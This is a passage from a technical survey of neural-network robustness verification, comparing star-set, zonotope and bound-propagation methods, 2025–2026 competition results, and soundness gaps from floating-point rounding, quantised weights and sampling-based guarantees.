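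The guarantee also covers only the chosen wrong class. In the example with $-1.5 \le \alpha \le 1.5$, the network never assigns the label B, but it assigns C to some images. A proof that rules out only B would therefore not show that the network keeps the label A.

Wang and colleagues say that an empty explanation can only mean that the network is fragile. But their test compares separate score ranges, which can overlap even when the correct class always has the higher score. With $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$, it would reject the centre pixel for target B, although A's score is always 0.3 higher than B's. Their proof that ViTaX finds the largest safe group in the ranking also assumes a complete solver, but the experiments used NNV's over-approximate star and its probabilistic method. An imprecise analysis can therefore produce a short or empty explanation even when the network is not fragile.

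## What has been proved, and at what cost

Tran and colleagues defined the layer-by-layer method in a 2020 paper that also reported its first large tests. They ran it on networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and ImageNet photographs, all on a desktop computer with 63 GB of memory.

### Handwritten digits

Tran and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network to recognise digits, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%, and tested each on 100 images that it classified correctly. The input sets came from the darkening attack described earlier, in which $d$ is the threshold for attacking a pixel and $\delta$ is the largest fraction of its value that may remain. They compared the over-approximate ImageStar method with two older methods, DeepPoly and the zonotope method DeepZ, which they had re-implemented in their own software.

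| Network | $d$ | $\delta$ | Proved, DeepPoly | Proved, ImageStar | Time, DeepPoly | Time, ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 0.01 | 84 | 87 | 18 s | 28 s |
| Small | 240 | 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 250 | 0.01 | 73 | 99 | 627 s | 257 s |
| Medium | 240 | 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 250 | 0.01 | 83 | 99 | 5,221 s | 232 s |
| Large | 240 | 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | out of memory | 1,523 s |

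The times are probably totals for 100 images, because a single ImageStar analysis of the small network took less than a second. The re-implemented zonotope method proved nothing on any of the three networks. On one image, it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 for DeepPoly and 0.74 for ImageStar.

ImageStar proved more cases than DeepPoly in every setting, and the gap was widest on the medium network. DeepPoly was faster on the small network, as expected of a method that solves no linear programs. But on the large network it ran out of memory in four of the nine settings and took almost 17 times as long as ImageStar in the other five. The re-implementation may account for much of this, so the experiment is better evidence about precision than about speed.

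For the small network, the number of proofs hardly depended on $\delta$. With $d = 250$, it was 87 for all three values of $\delta$ tested. Lowering $d$ to 240, which exposes more pixels to the attack, reduced it to between 71 and 73. The small effect of $\delta$ suggests that the network really does mislabel many of the unproved images when the attack turns pixels almost black.

Tran and colleagues also remark that deeper networks seem to be more robust. Three digit-recognition networks and two VGG networks are weak evidence for that, and the networks may be robust on some of the images for which robustness was not proved.

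### VGG16 and VGG19

For the VGG networks, the input sets were the line segments described earlier, for 20 photographs of bell peppers. The segments started 96%, 97% or 98% of the way to the adversarial example and had a length $\delta_{\max}$ of $10^{-7}$ or $2 \times 10^{-7}$ of the full distance.

On VGG16, ImageStar and DeepPoly each proved robustness for 17 of the 20 photographs in every setting. On VGG19, each proved it for all 20 at 96% and 97%, and for 19 at 98%. ImageStar took between 314 and 339 seconds per setting. DeepPoly took about as long, except in two settings, where it took 469 and 885 seconds. Few pixels change sign on such a short segment, so a tighter treatment of unstable pixels could improve the results very little.

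Tran and colleagues then compared exact and over-approximate analysis on a single photograph, using 12 segments per network (six starting points, each with two lengths). On VGG16, both methods proved all 12 segments robust. The exact method took about 64 seconds per segment and the over-approximate one about 60. On VGG19, the methods agreed on the eight segments that started at 97% or earlier. On the four that started at 98% or later, the exact method returned "not robust" and the over-approximate one returned "unknown".

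The exact method usually took only a little longer, though on one VGG19 segment it took 1,770 seconds against 197, and on another segment it was faster. With only one predicate variable, the number of stars stays low, so these timings are weak evidence of how long exact analysis would take if many pixels varied.

### A test in which DeepZ was faster

The comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs used DeepZ's original software, ERAN, and a network with two max-pooling layers. The test covered the 48 of 100 chosen images that the network classified correctly. This comparison used the original attack, which brightens pixels whose values are at least $1 - \delta$.

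| $\delta$ | Proved, DeepZ | Proved, ImageStar | Time, DeepZ | Time, ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 s | 78 s |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 s | 155 s |
| 0.010 | 46 | 47 | 123 s | 154 s |
| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 s | 454 s |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 s | 468 s |

ImageStar proved robustness for at most two more images than DeepZ did. ImageStar's running time grew sixfold from the smallest input sets to the largest, while DeepZ's grew by 12%, because DeepZ solves no linear programs.

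This result also casts doubt on the digit experiment. The original DeepZ was nearly as precise as ImageStar here, whereas the re-implemented version proved nothing there. The networks and attacks differed, but a gap that large may have come from the re-implementation rather than from zonotopes themselves.

### The size of the input set

Tran and colleagues criticised earlier work for stressing the size of the network over the size of the input set, and their timings support this criticism. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, yet one analysis of it took about a minute. On the digit networks with $d = 250$, tripling $\delta$ from 0.005 to 0.015 made the ImageStar analysis 3 times slower on the small network, 14 times slower on the medium one and 7 times slower on the large one. At $\delta = 0.015$, the large network took less time than the medium one for all three values of $d$.

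A larger input set makes more pixels unstable, which increases the number of linear programs to solve. Solving these programs already took up most of the running time on VGG19. A larger set also needs more memory and makes over-approximate proofs more likely to fail.

### Hybrid zonotopes against α-CROWN

Zhang and Xu tested their hybrid zonotopes on similar darkening attacks, using 1,000 randomly chosen digits and two convolutional networks. They compared their method with α-CROWN, which propagates linear bounds and adjusts the slope of the line that bounds each ReLU from below.

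| Network | $d$ | $\delta$ | Proved, hybrid zonotopes | Proved, α-CROWN | Time per image, hybrid zonotopes | Time per image, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 0.01 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.51 s | 0.26 s |
| Small | 230 | 0.015 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.71 s | 0.34 s |
| Small | 200 | 0.05 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 s | 0.59 s |
| Large | 245 | 0.01 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.81 s | 0.32 s |
| Large | 230 | 0.015 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.42 s | 0.41 s |
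| Large | 200 | 0.05 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 s | 0.66 s |

The more detailed sets made a difference only for the strongest attack. On the large network, using them proved 21 more images out of 1,000 robust but took 5.5 times the computation. Unlike α-CROWN on its own, the full verifier α,β-CROWN splits ReLUs and might have proved some of those 21 images robust too, but Zhang and Xu did not include it.

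They also applied their neuron reduction to a CIFAR-10 network and state that it removed 90% of the neurons in each layer. Their own figures do not bear this out:

| Layer | Original neurons | Removed, pixel change 0.001 | Removed, pixel change 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 8,192 | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 512 | 89.1% | 90.0% |
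| 6 | 512 | 83.6% | 47.5% |

The claim is true of the network as a whole, which lost about 94% of its neurons in both cases. But with the larger pixel change, 269 of the 512 neurons in the sixth layer remained. A larger pixel change widens the neurons' ranges, so fewer of them stay within the method's tolerance. Reduction and reachability analysis together took 3.19 seconds on average. Zhang and Xu report no proof rate for this network, so the experiment does not show how much less precise the reduction made the analysis.

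### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful verifiers now compute a lower bound on each margin instead of building an output set. They divide the problem into cases only when the bound is too low. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, works this way.

The variant of the running example with one varying pixel shows the steps. The correct class is A, and its margin over B is $0.3 + p_{11} - p_{22}$, where both $p_{11}$ and $p_{22}$ equal $\max(0, \alpha)$ and $-1 \le \alpha \le 1$. To find a lower bound, the verifier replaces $p_{11}$ by a lower line $\lambda\alpha$ with $0 \le \lambda \le 1$, and $p_{22}$ by its upper line $\tfrac12(1+\alpha)$:

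$$0.3 + \lambda\alpha - \tfrac12(1+\alpha) = -0.2 + \big(\lambda - \tfrac12\big)\alpha \;\ge\; -0.2 - \big|\lambda - \tfrac12\big|.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$, the two choices in DeepPoly, the bound is $-0.7$. Gradient ascent on the slope finds $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and raises the bound to $-0.2$, which is what the over-approximate star gives, but without a linear program. (The α in the verifier's name stands for these slopes, not for the predicate variable.)

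For the margin over C, which is $1.2 - p_{11} - p_{21}$, the upper lines give

$$1.2 - \tfrac12(1+\alpha) - \tfrac12(1-\alpha) = 0.2.$$

This is positive, so C can never win and needs no further work.

The bound for B is still negative, so the verifier branches on the sign of the top-left pixel. In the branch $\alpha \ge 0$, $p_{11}$ is simply $\alpha$, and the margin over B is at least $-0.2 + \tfrac12\alpha$. Minimising this over the original range would give $-0.7$, because that range still includes $\alpha = -1$. The verifier therefore subtracts $\mu\alpha$ for some $\mu \ge 0$. This can only lower the expression when $\alpha \ge 0$, so the result remains a valid bound in this branch:

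$$-0.2 + \big(\tfrac12 - \mu\big)\alpha.$$

The best choice is $\mu = \tfrac12$, which gives $-0.2$. Such multipliers are the β in the verifier's name.

The bound is no better than before the split because the upper line for $p_{22}$ still allows its pixel to be negative. The verifier can either branch on that pixel too or recompute its range within the branch. Recomputing the range shows that the pixel is never negative when $\alpha \ge 0$, so $p_{22} = \alpha$ and the margin is exactly 0.3. When $\alpha \le 0$, both values are zero and the margin is again 0.3, which completes the proof for B. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, a technique for tightening ranges after a split (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

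Here the verifier cut the input set at the same point as the exact star method, $\alpha = 0$, but the two methods differ much more in a large network. The exact star method has to split at every unstable pixel, whereas branch and bound stops splitting a branch as soon as its bounds on the margins are positive. The branches are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The number of branches still grows exponentially in the worst case.

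### The 2026 competition

In the main part of the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 tasks in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the winner and for the tools that use star sets:

| Place | Tool | Main technique | Points | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | a mixture that includes star sets | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
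| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |

n2v is a Python successor to NNV. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines star sets with bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. The scores do not show how much the star sets contributed.

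On convolutional networks, the gap between the star-set tools and the leading tools depends heavily on the benchmark. Each cell in the next table gives the number of properties a tool proved, followed by the number it refuted with a counterexample. A dash means the results list no solved task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 |
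| Indoor objects, moving camera | 100 | 93 + 6 | 93 + 6 | 92 + 4 | 91 + 5 | 50 + 2 |
| Malware | 150 | 121 + 29 | 121 + 27 | 119 + 17 | 40 + 20 | 79 + 8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 93 + 12 | 0 + 32 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 80 + 10 | 0 + 35 | – |
| Networks trained for verification | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 0 + 3 | 0 + 4 | – |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | – | – | – |

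NNV nearly matches the winner on the first three benchmarks but falls behind on the residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The α,β-CROWN team proposed those two benchmarks and removed most of the tasks that plain bound propagation could prove. This makes the benchmarks harder for every tool, but also tailors them to branch and bound.

Stanley Bak, who also co-wrote the ImageStar paper and belongs to the nnenum and Vibecheck teams, wrote the VGG16 benchmark. Its 18 tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, and NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, proved 15 each. The NNV, n2v and nnenum teams list the benchmark among those they entered, but none of these tools appears in its results, from which the organisers omit any tool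 that ran out of time on every task.

The VGG16 results partly supersede the 2020 conclusion that large networks can be analysed only with small input sets. A set in which every input value varies has 150,528 dimensions, whereas the line segments used in 2020 had one. However, the benchmark's description does not specify how far the values can vary, so the sets may still be very narrow.

For his benchmark of networks trained for verification, Konstantin Kaulen first ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%, leaving them undecided. Timeouts were more common for some networks than others, so they can affect which network looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 per value, a standard network had a proven accuracy of 66.0% and a wider one 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 6.6%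 of the standard network's tasks and 14.3% of the wider one's. If all the undecided images were robust, the true figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the wider network would rank higher.

Traffic sign networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$ are another unsolved case. No tool proved any of the 45 tasks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and left the other nine undecided.

### How this compares with 2025

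Seven tools entered the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its main part. Its organisers observed that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors, and Ladner and colleagues reach the same conclusion for 2026. NNV came fifth in both years, with 50% of the available points in 2025 and 48% in 2026. nnenum's share fell from 46% to 20%.

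NNV improved on some benchmarks used in both 2025 and 2026. The number of malware tasks it solved rose from 53 of 150 to 136, and the number of ACAS Xu aircraft network tasks rose from 110 to 177 of 186. The tasks are partly redrawn each year, so these comparisons are rough.

Penalties lowered nnenum's score in 2026. The organisers counted 58 of its results as wrong or as missing a valid counterexample, 54 of them on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without any penalties, it would have scored about 617 and still placed eleventh. It ranked low mainly because it solved tasks in only 12 of the 24 benchmarks.

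Some of NNV's 2025 results on CIFAR-100 are in doubt. NNV reported 190 of the 200 tasks as robust, far more than any other tool, and found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 tasks, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. When the organisers rescored the competition with a small allowance for rounding, Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of NNV's results as wrong, and NNV dropped to sixth place, behind nnenum.

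NNV's entry that year included its probabilistic method for large networks, which may have produced those verdicts. If so, they were not proofs, although the competition gave them the same points. NNV's 2026 entry, which also included the method, had no wrong results, but it is unclear how many of its 93 "robust" verdicts on CIFAR-100 were obtained with star sets.

### Is the whole output set worth computing?

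A robustness verdict requires only the sign of each margin. For VGG16 that means 999 lower bounds, whereas the output set describes how all thousand scores can vary together. One can therefore object that building the set is wasted work. In the example above, bound propagation ruled out class C without splitting anything, while the exact star method would have split the set even if C had been the only rival.

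The competition results support this objection for large image classifiers, but part of the performance gap may come from hardware and programming. NNV's star-set methods run only on ordinary processors, and nnenum ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Another part of the gap is harder to remove, because bound propagation consists mostly of matrix operations, which suit graphics processors well, while star sets depend on solving many linear programs.

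Avoiding the output set is not enough to win. The organisers included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without branching. It proved 544 properties, while NNV proved 1,028. The leading tools do well because they combine bounds that are quick to compute with well-chosen splits. Star sets remain competitive when the input has few dimensions. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, nnenum proved all 139 of the properties that the winner proved.

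One argument for reachable sets is that the same set can be used for more than one purpose. Tran and colleagues reused the same stars to check several requirements and to recover every misclassified input. A plot of the output set also shows which wrong class comes closest to outscoring the correct one, although lower bounds on the margins show that too.

Tumlin and colleagues give an example in which tracking sets allowed more robustness proofs. They took a fully connected digit-classification network with five hidden layers and let the weights of one layer vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error from storing weights in eight bits. Their star-set method proved that 69 of 100 images kept their label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Their method adds variables for the uncertain weights, which slow the analysis considerably when a wide layer or several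 layers vary.

Computing a set is most clearly justified for control systems. When a network steers a machine, its possible commands determine the machine's possible next states, which are then the network's possible next inputs. An analysis can carry an over-approximation of the set from one step to the next, but not a bound on one margin, so even here the exact set isn't necessary. CORA, for example, uses zonotopes for these control loops.

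Some control questions can also be answered without sets. One benchmark in 2026 concerned a network that flies a simulated drone. To show that the flight is stable, it is enough to prove that a function of the drone's state, called a Lyapunov function, keeps decreasing, so the proof only has to consider a single step instead of endless motion. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 tasks, proving 68 and refuting 12. NNV found nine counterexamples but proved none of the tasks. Someone must first find a suitable function, and without one, the analysis has to follow the set of states through time.

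Of the results that reachable-set analysis can provide, the complete set of misclassified inputs is the hardest to get by other methods, because a verifier that stops at the first counterexample does not find the others. Only exact analysis can compute this set, and exact analysis has so far been practical mainly when few input values vary, as with the aircraft networks and the VGG line segments. When every pixel of a photograph may change, the tools that finish are usually those that compute only the margins.

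## What a proof of this kind leaves uncovered

A robustness proof covers a mathematical function with fixed weights and real-number arithmetic, on one set of images. The deployed system may round its numbers, store its weights less precisely and receive images outside that set. For very large networks, the verdict may also rest on samples instead of a set that contains every possible output.

### Rounding can reverse a near-tie

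Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, stores 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers in this format are $2^{-23}$ apart, about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. If two scores differ by less than that, rounding can make them equal or reverse their order.

This can happen in the example with classes A, B and C. Let the centre pixel be $2 + \alpha$ with $|\alpha| \le 1.2 - 10^{-9}$. The lowest margin of A over C is then $10^{-9}$, so the exact verdict is "robust". In single precision, however, a centre pixel of 3.199999999 rounds to about 3.20000005, and the weights 0.3 and 0.9 are also rounded. The score for A comes to 1.5 and the score for C to about 1.50000012, so the network classifies the image as C.

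In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced such failures systematically. They trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For 32 images from each dataset, they dimmed the image until MIPVerify only just reported "robust". They used the verifier to find the permitted image with the lowest margin, then made random changes to it, of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at a time, until the network mislabelled it. The altered image always stayed within the set that MIPVerify had reported as safe.

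Jia and Rinard tried this with five routines for computing a convolution and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of those successes, 32 came with the Winograd routine, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, and 15 with the default routine for ordinary processors. These numbers don't show how often rounding affects ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept.

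Over-approximation gives some protection against rounding errors. The bound-propagation method CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such narrow cases. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false proof by designing the network. In their network, one score is a ReLU output that is always zero in real arithmetic, and the other is fixed at $10^{-7}$. Rounding errors can lift the first score above the second, and Jia and Rinard found inputs for which this happened with all five routines.

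One remedy is to require a larger margin. If every computed score is within $E$ of its true value, a margin above $2E$ is enough, and a reachable-set method already computes a lower bound on the margin. But $E$ is hard to find, and it depends on both the network and the routine. A fixed threshold doesn't work, because a hostile designer can rescale the scores. Proving robustness on a slightly larger input set doesn't guarantee safety either. The linear-programming solvers in star-set methods usually work in floating point too, so a small error in a pixel's range could make an unstable pixel look stable.

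Quantisation, which restricts numbers to a coarse grid, can remove rounding error from a layer's sums. If every value entering the layer is a multiple of $s_0$, every weight is a multiple of $s_1$, and there is no bias, then each exact sum is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. When this spacing is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

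### The order of additions

Some verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting interval contains the exact real-number output, but Szász and colleagues prove that it may not contain the output of the deployed network. In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, for example,

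$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1,$$

because the format cannot store $2^{24} + 1$. In double precision, both results are 1.

Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added a neuron that sums fixed numbers, and the network gives wrong labels if the sum differs from its usual value. In the version hardest to detect, the neuron adds 512 ones, then $2^{53}$, then $-2^{53}$. In double precision, adding these from left to right gives 512. If $2^{53}$ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0.

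In tests of eight verifiers across ten set-ups, no set-up detected this backdoor or another that responds to a change between single and double precision. The tests did not include any star-set tools, but a star-set tool that analyses only the real-number function would have the same problem.

The hardest backdoor never became active in any of the eight software and hardware environments that Szász and colleagues tried. An easier one did become active, but all ten set-ups detected it. With the same library and type of processor, the network's accuracy was 98.11% when it processed images ten at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

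Such extreme behaviour occurs only if someone designs the network to produce it. In an ordinary network, a different order usually changes the scores very little and matters only when the top scores are nearly tied. The risk is therefore greatest when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order and with the same precision, interval arithmetic that follows those steps gives bounds that contain its output. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for every order that might occur. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest sum, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

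PyRAT, the zonotope tool that came third in the 2026 competition, has a mode that accounts for floating-point errors, but Ladner and colleagues describe it as sound only on ordinary processors. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025, but its team chose one with a graphics processor in 2026, so some of its proofs that year may not have soundly accounted for these errors. The objection about the order of additions also applies on an ordinary processor, unless the analysis covers the order the deployed network uses.

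### Checking the answers of verification tools

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small amount. One tool could therefore prove the network robust on the specified input set while another found a misclassified image just outside it, and these contradictory answers could both count as correct.

In 2026, Ladner and colleagues allowed no tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted image through a fixed version of the same software and checked the scores. If the scores violated the requirement with no tolerance, the counterexample was valid and could overturn another tool's "robust" verdict. If the scores fell short of a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the organisers neither penalised the tool nor used its result against others. The reference software also rounds its results, so borderline verdicts still depend on the choice of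 software, though anyone can reproduce them.

False "robust" verdicts are harder to detect. In 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "robust" for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. No tool found a counterexample, but the organisers later traced Marabou's results to a problem with an external solver and judged them unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, cite this case as a reason to test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They train each network to mislabel a chosen image inside the permitted set and also to resist attacks. The wrong class only has to win by a small margin, because a large one would make the image easier for an attack to find. Each round of training also reuses attacks from recent rounds, since learning to resist new attacks can make the network vulnerable to old ones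 again. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind with 60 tasks. Vibecheck proved 14 and found counterexamples for 39, with no penalties. α,β-CROWN proved 14, found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Tools can be penalized for invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so the penalty counts do not show how many proofs were false. The star-set tool n2v found 14 counterexamples and proved nothing, and neither NNV nor nnenum appears in the results. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the soundness of star-set software.

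The vision-transformer benchmark still has the weakness that affected it in 2023. In 2026, the tool ACT reported "robust" for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its answers may have been correct, but the competition had no way to check them. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

### Weights that differ from the ones analysed

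Definition 1 also fixes the network's weights, but engineers often quantise them to save memory. Eight bits can represent 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values, which is $1/510$ of the weight range, or about 0.2%.

NNV's method for uncertain weights, ModelStar, treats each change in a weight as another variable. Take the original image in the main running example, for which the pooled values are $(3, 1)$, and let each of the six weights in the fully connected layer change by up to $\rho$. The scores become

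$$s_1 = 3 + 3\delta_{11} + \delta_{12}, \qquad s_2 = 1.75 + 3\delta_{21} + \delta_{22}, \qquad s_3 = 1 + 3\delta_{31} + \delta_{32},$$

where every $\delta$ lies between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. This is an exact star set with six predicate variables. The lowest margin is $1.25 - 8\rho$ over class 2 and $2 - 8\rho$ over class 3, so the image keeps its label for any $\rho$ below 0.15625.

If the image varies as well, the first score contains products such as $\delta_{11}\alpha_1$, which linear inequalities can only enclose. Varying the weights of two successive layers also creates products. Tumlin and colleagues therefore compute the exact set only for a single image and one uncertain layer, and only up to that layer's output. When several layers vary, they use an over-approximation.

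In the previous section's experiment, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 digits kept their label, but this does not show that a network stored in eight bits is safe. Quantisation normally changes the weights of every layer at once, whereas the experiment varied one layer at a time. The experiment also used a fully connected network, so it does not show how well ModelStar works on convolutional layers, although ModelStar accepts them. Finally, quantised hardware often rounds the intermediate results too. ModelStar does not yet model this fixed-point arithmetic, so its proofs cover slight changes to the weights but assume that the network otherwise calculates exactly.

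The layer-by-layer definition itself extends easily to uncertain weights. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, in *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, give every weight and bias an interval of possible values and define

$$R_i = \{\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wy + b) : W \in \mathbf{W}_i,\; b \in \mathbf{b}_i,\; y \in R_{i-1}\,\},$$

where $\mathbf{W}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_i$ contain all the allowed weight matrices and bias vectors. If every interval has zero width, this is the ordinary definition for a fully connected ReLU network.

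The computation of these sets uses star sets whose centre and generators have intervals as entries. An affine layer multiplies the intervals, which is fast and sound but loses the fact that the same weight multiplies both the centre and the generators. For example, suppose a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies the value $-1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the product is always zero, but the interval star allows anything from $-0.2$ to $0.2$.

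### One set around one image

Once deployed, a network receives images that nobody had when it was verified. Proofs around a thousand test images can show how often the network is robust on images of that kind, but they don't guarantee anything about the next image.

Adding more local proofs does not fill the gap. If each of 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, the box of allowed images occupies at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible images. This fraction exaggerates the problem because almost all of that space is meaningless noise, but nobody can list every realistic image in advance.

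Global robustness concerns all inputs at once. It can't simply mean that any two nearby inputs receive the same label, because a classifier with more than one label has boundaries, and there are always two inputs very close together on opposite sides of a boundary. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, therefore use definitions that take the network's confidence into account. Confidence here is the softmax probability of the class the network chooses. In an earlier definition, a confidently classified input must share its label with all its neighbours:

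$$\operatorname{conf}(x) \ge \kappa \;\text{ and }\; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{class}(x) = \operatorname{class}(x').$$

Athavale and colleagues found that even networks that seemed secure could give two nearby inputs different labels. They proposed a weaker condition, which requires equal labels only if the network is confident about both inputs. This suits a system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

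A classifier with one input $t$ and scores $t$ and $-t$ shows the difference. Its confidence is at least 90% when $|t| \ge \tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.1$, and its label changes at $t = 0$. The earlier definition therefore holds only for changes to $t$ smaller than about 1.1. The weaker definition holds for changes up to about 2.2, the distance between the two regions of high confidence.

Proving either condition involves comparing two runs of the network. Analysing the runs separately would lose the fact that their inputs are close. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by computing a zonotope for each run together with a third zonotope for the difference. In an affine layer the bias cancels, so the difference is simply multiplied by the weights:

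$$(Wx + b) - (Wx' + b) = W(x - x').$$

For ReLU layers they enclose the difference between the two outputs, which can never be larger than the difference between the two inputs.

According to Athavale and colleagues, the previous leading method handled networks with 15 ReLUs. Their method, TwoSafe, handles layers of up to 500 ReLUs, or six layers of 50, with as many as 561 inputs. Their case studies include networks that classify particles at CERN and human movements recorded by wearable devices. This is a large advance, but these networks are still far smaller than VGG16.

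Even a global proof would not show that the labels are correct, because a network that confidently assigns every input to the same class satisfies both definitions.

### When the set comes from samples

NNV's probabilistic method, meant for networks too large for sound analysis, uses samples to construct a set $\hat{R}$ that probably contains most outputs. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which it draws inputs. With the settings that Tumlin and colleagues used, the guarantee is

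$$\Pr_{\text{samples}}\Big(\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x) \in \hat{R}\big) \ge 0.999\Big) \ge 0.999.$$

The inner probability is the coverage, the chance that the output for a new random input lies in the set. The outer probability is the confidence, which accounts for the chance that the method drew unrepresentative samples and built a set that is too small.

As described earlier, the method enlarges a simpler model's output set to allow for that model's errors, which it measures on $m$ samples. Suppose it allows for every error except the largest. The coverage then falls below 99.9% only if at most one sample has an error among the worst 0.1% of the distribution. The probability of this is

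$$0.999^m + m \cdot 0.001 \cdot 0.999^{m-1}.$$

This first drops below 0.001 at $m = 9{,}230$, which matches the number of samples that Tumlin and colleagues used.

Definition 1 covers every input and involves no distribution or confidence level. The probabilistic set may omit the outputs of up to one input in a thousand, even when the samples are representative. If the centre pixel $u$ of the main running example is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, the set may omit the outputs for an interval of $u$ values 0.002 wide, and every image in that interval could be misclassified.

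In high dimensions, the inputs an attacker wants can be far rarer than one in a thousand. Suppose a margin equals 1 minus the sum of the changes to 784 pixels, and each change is between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. An attacker who raises every pixel by 0.01 lowers the margin to $-6.84$. But if the changes are random, independent and uniform, they mostly cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so fewer than one random image in a billion is misclassified. A set that contained only positive margins would therefore satisfy the guarantee, although the network is not robust. NNV's simpler model might reveal the problem in this case, but the guarantee does not ensure that it will.

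A probabilistic guarantee is more useful against random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the sampling distribution matches the real one. It also takes less computation to obtain, since the time depends mainly on running the network and not on the number of unstable pixels. Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on TinyYOLO, an object detector, with changes of up to 1 level out of 255. They chose three of the benchmark's 72 properties at random, and all three passed in 111 to 132 seconds each.

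Confidence falls when someone relies on several such results together. If each result has a 0.1% chance of resting on unrepresentative samples, the confidence that three results are all valid is at least 99.7%. For all 72 properties, the same calculation would guarantee only 92.8%. Sound proofs don't have this problem, because their conclusions are all true however many are combined.

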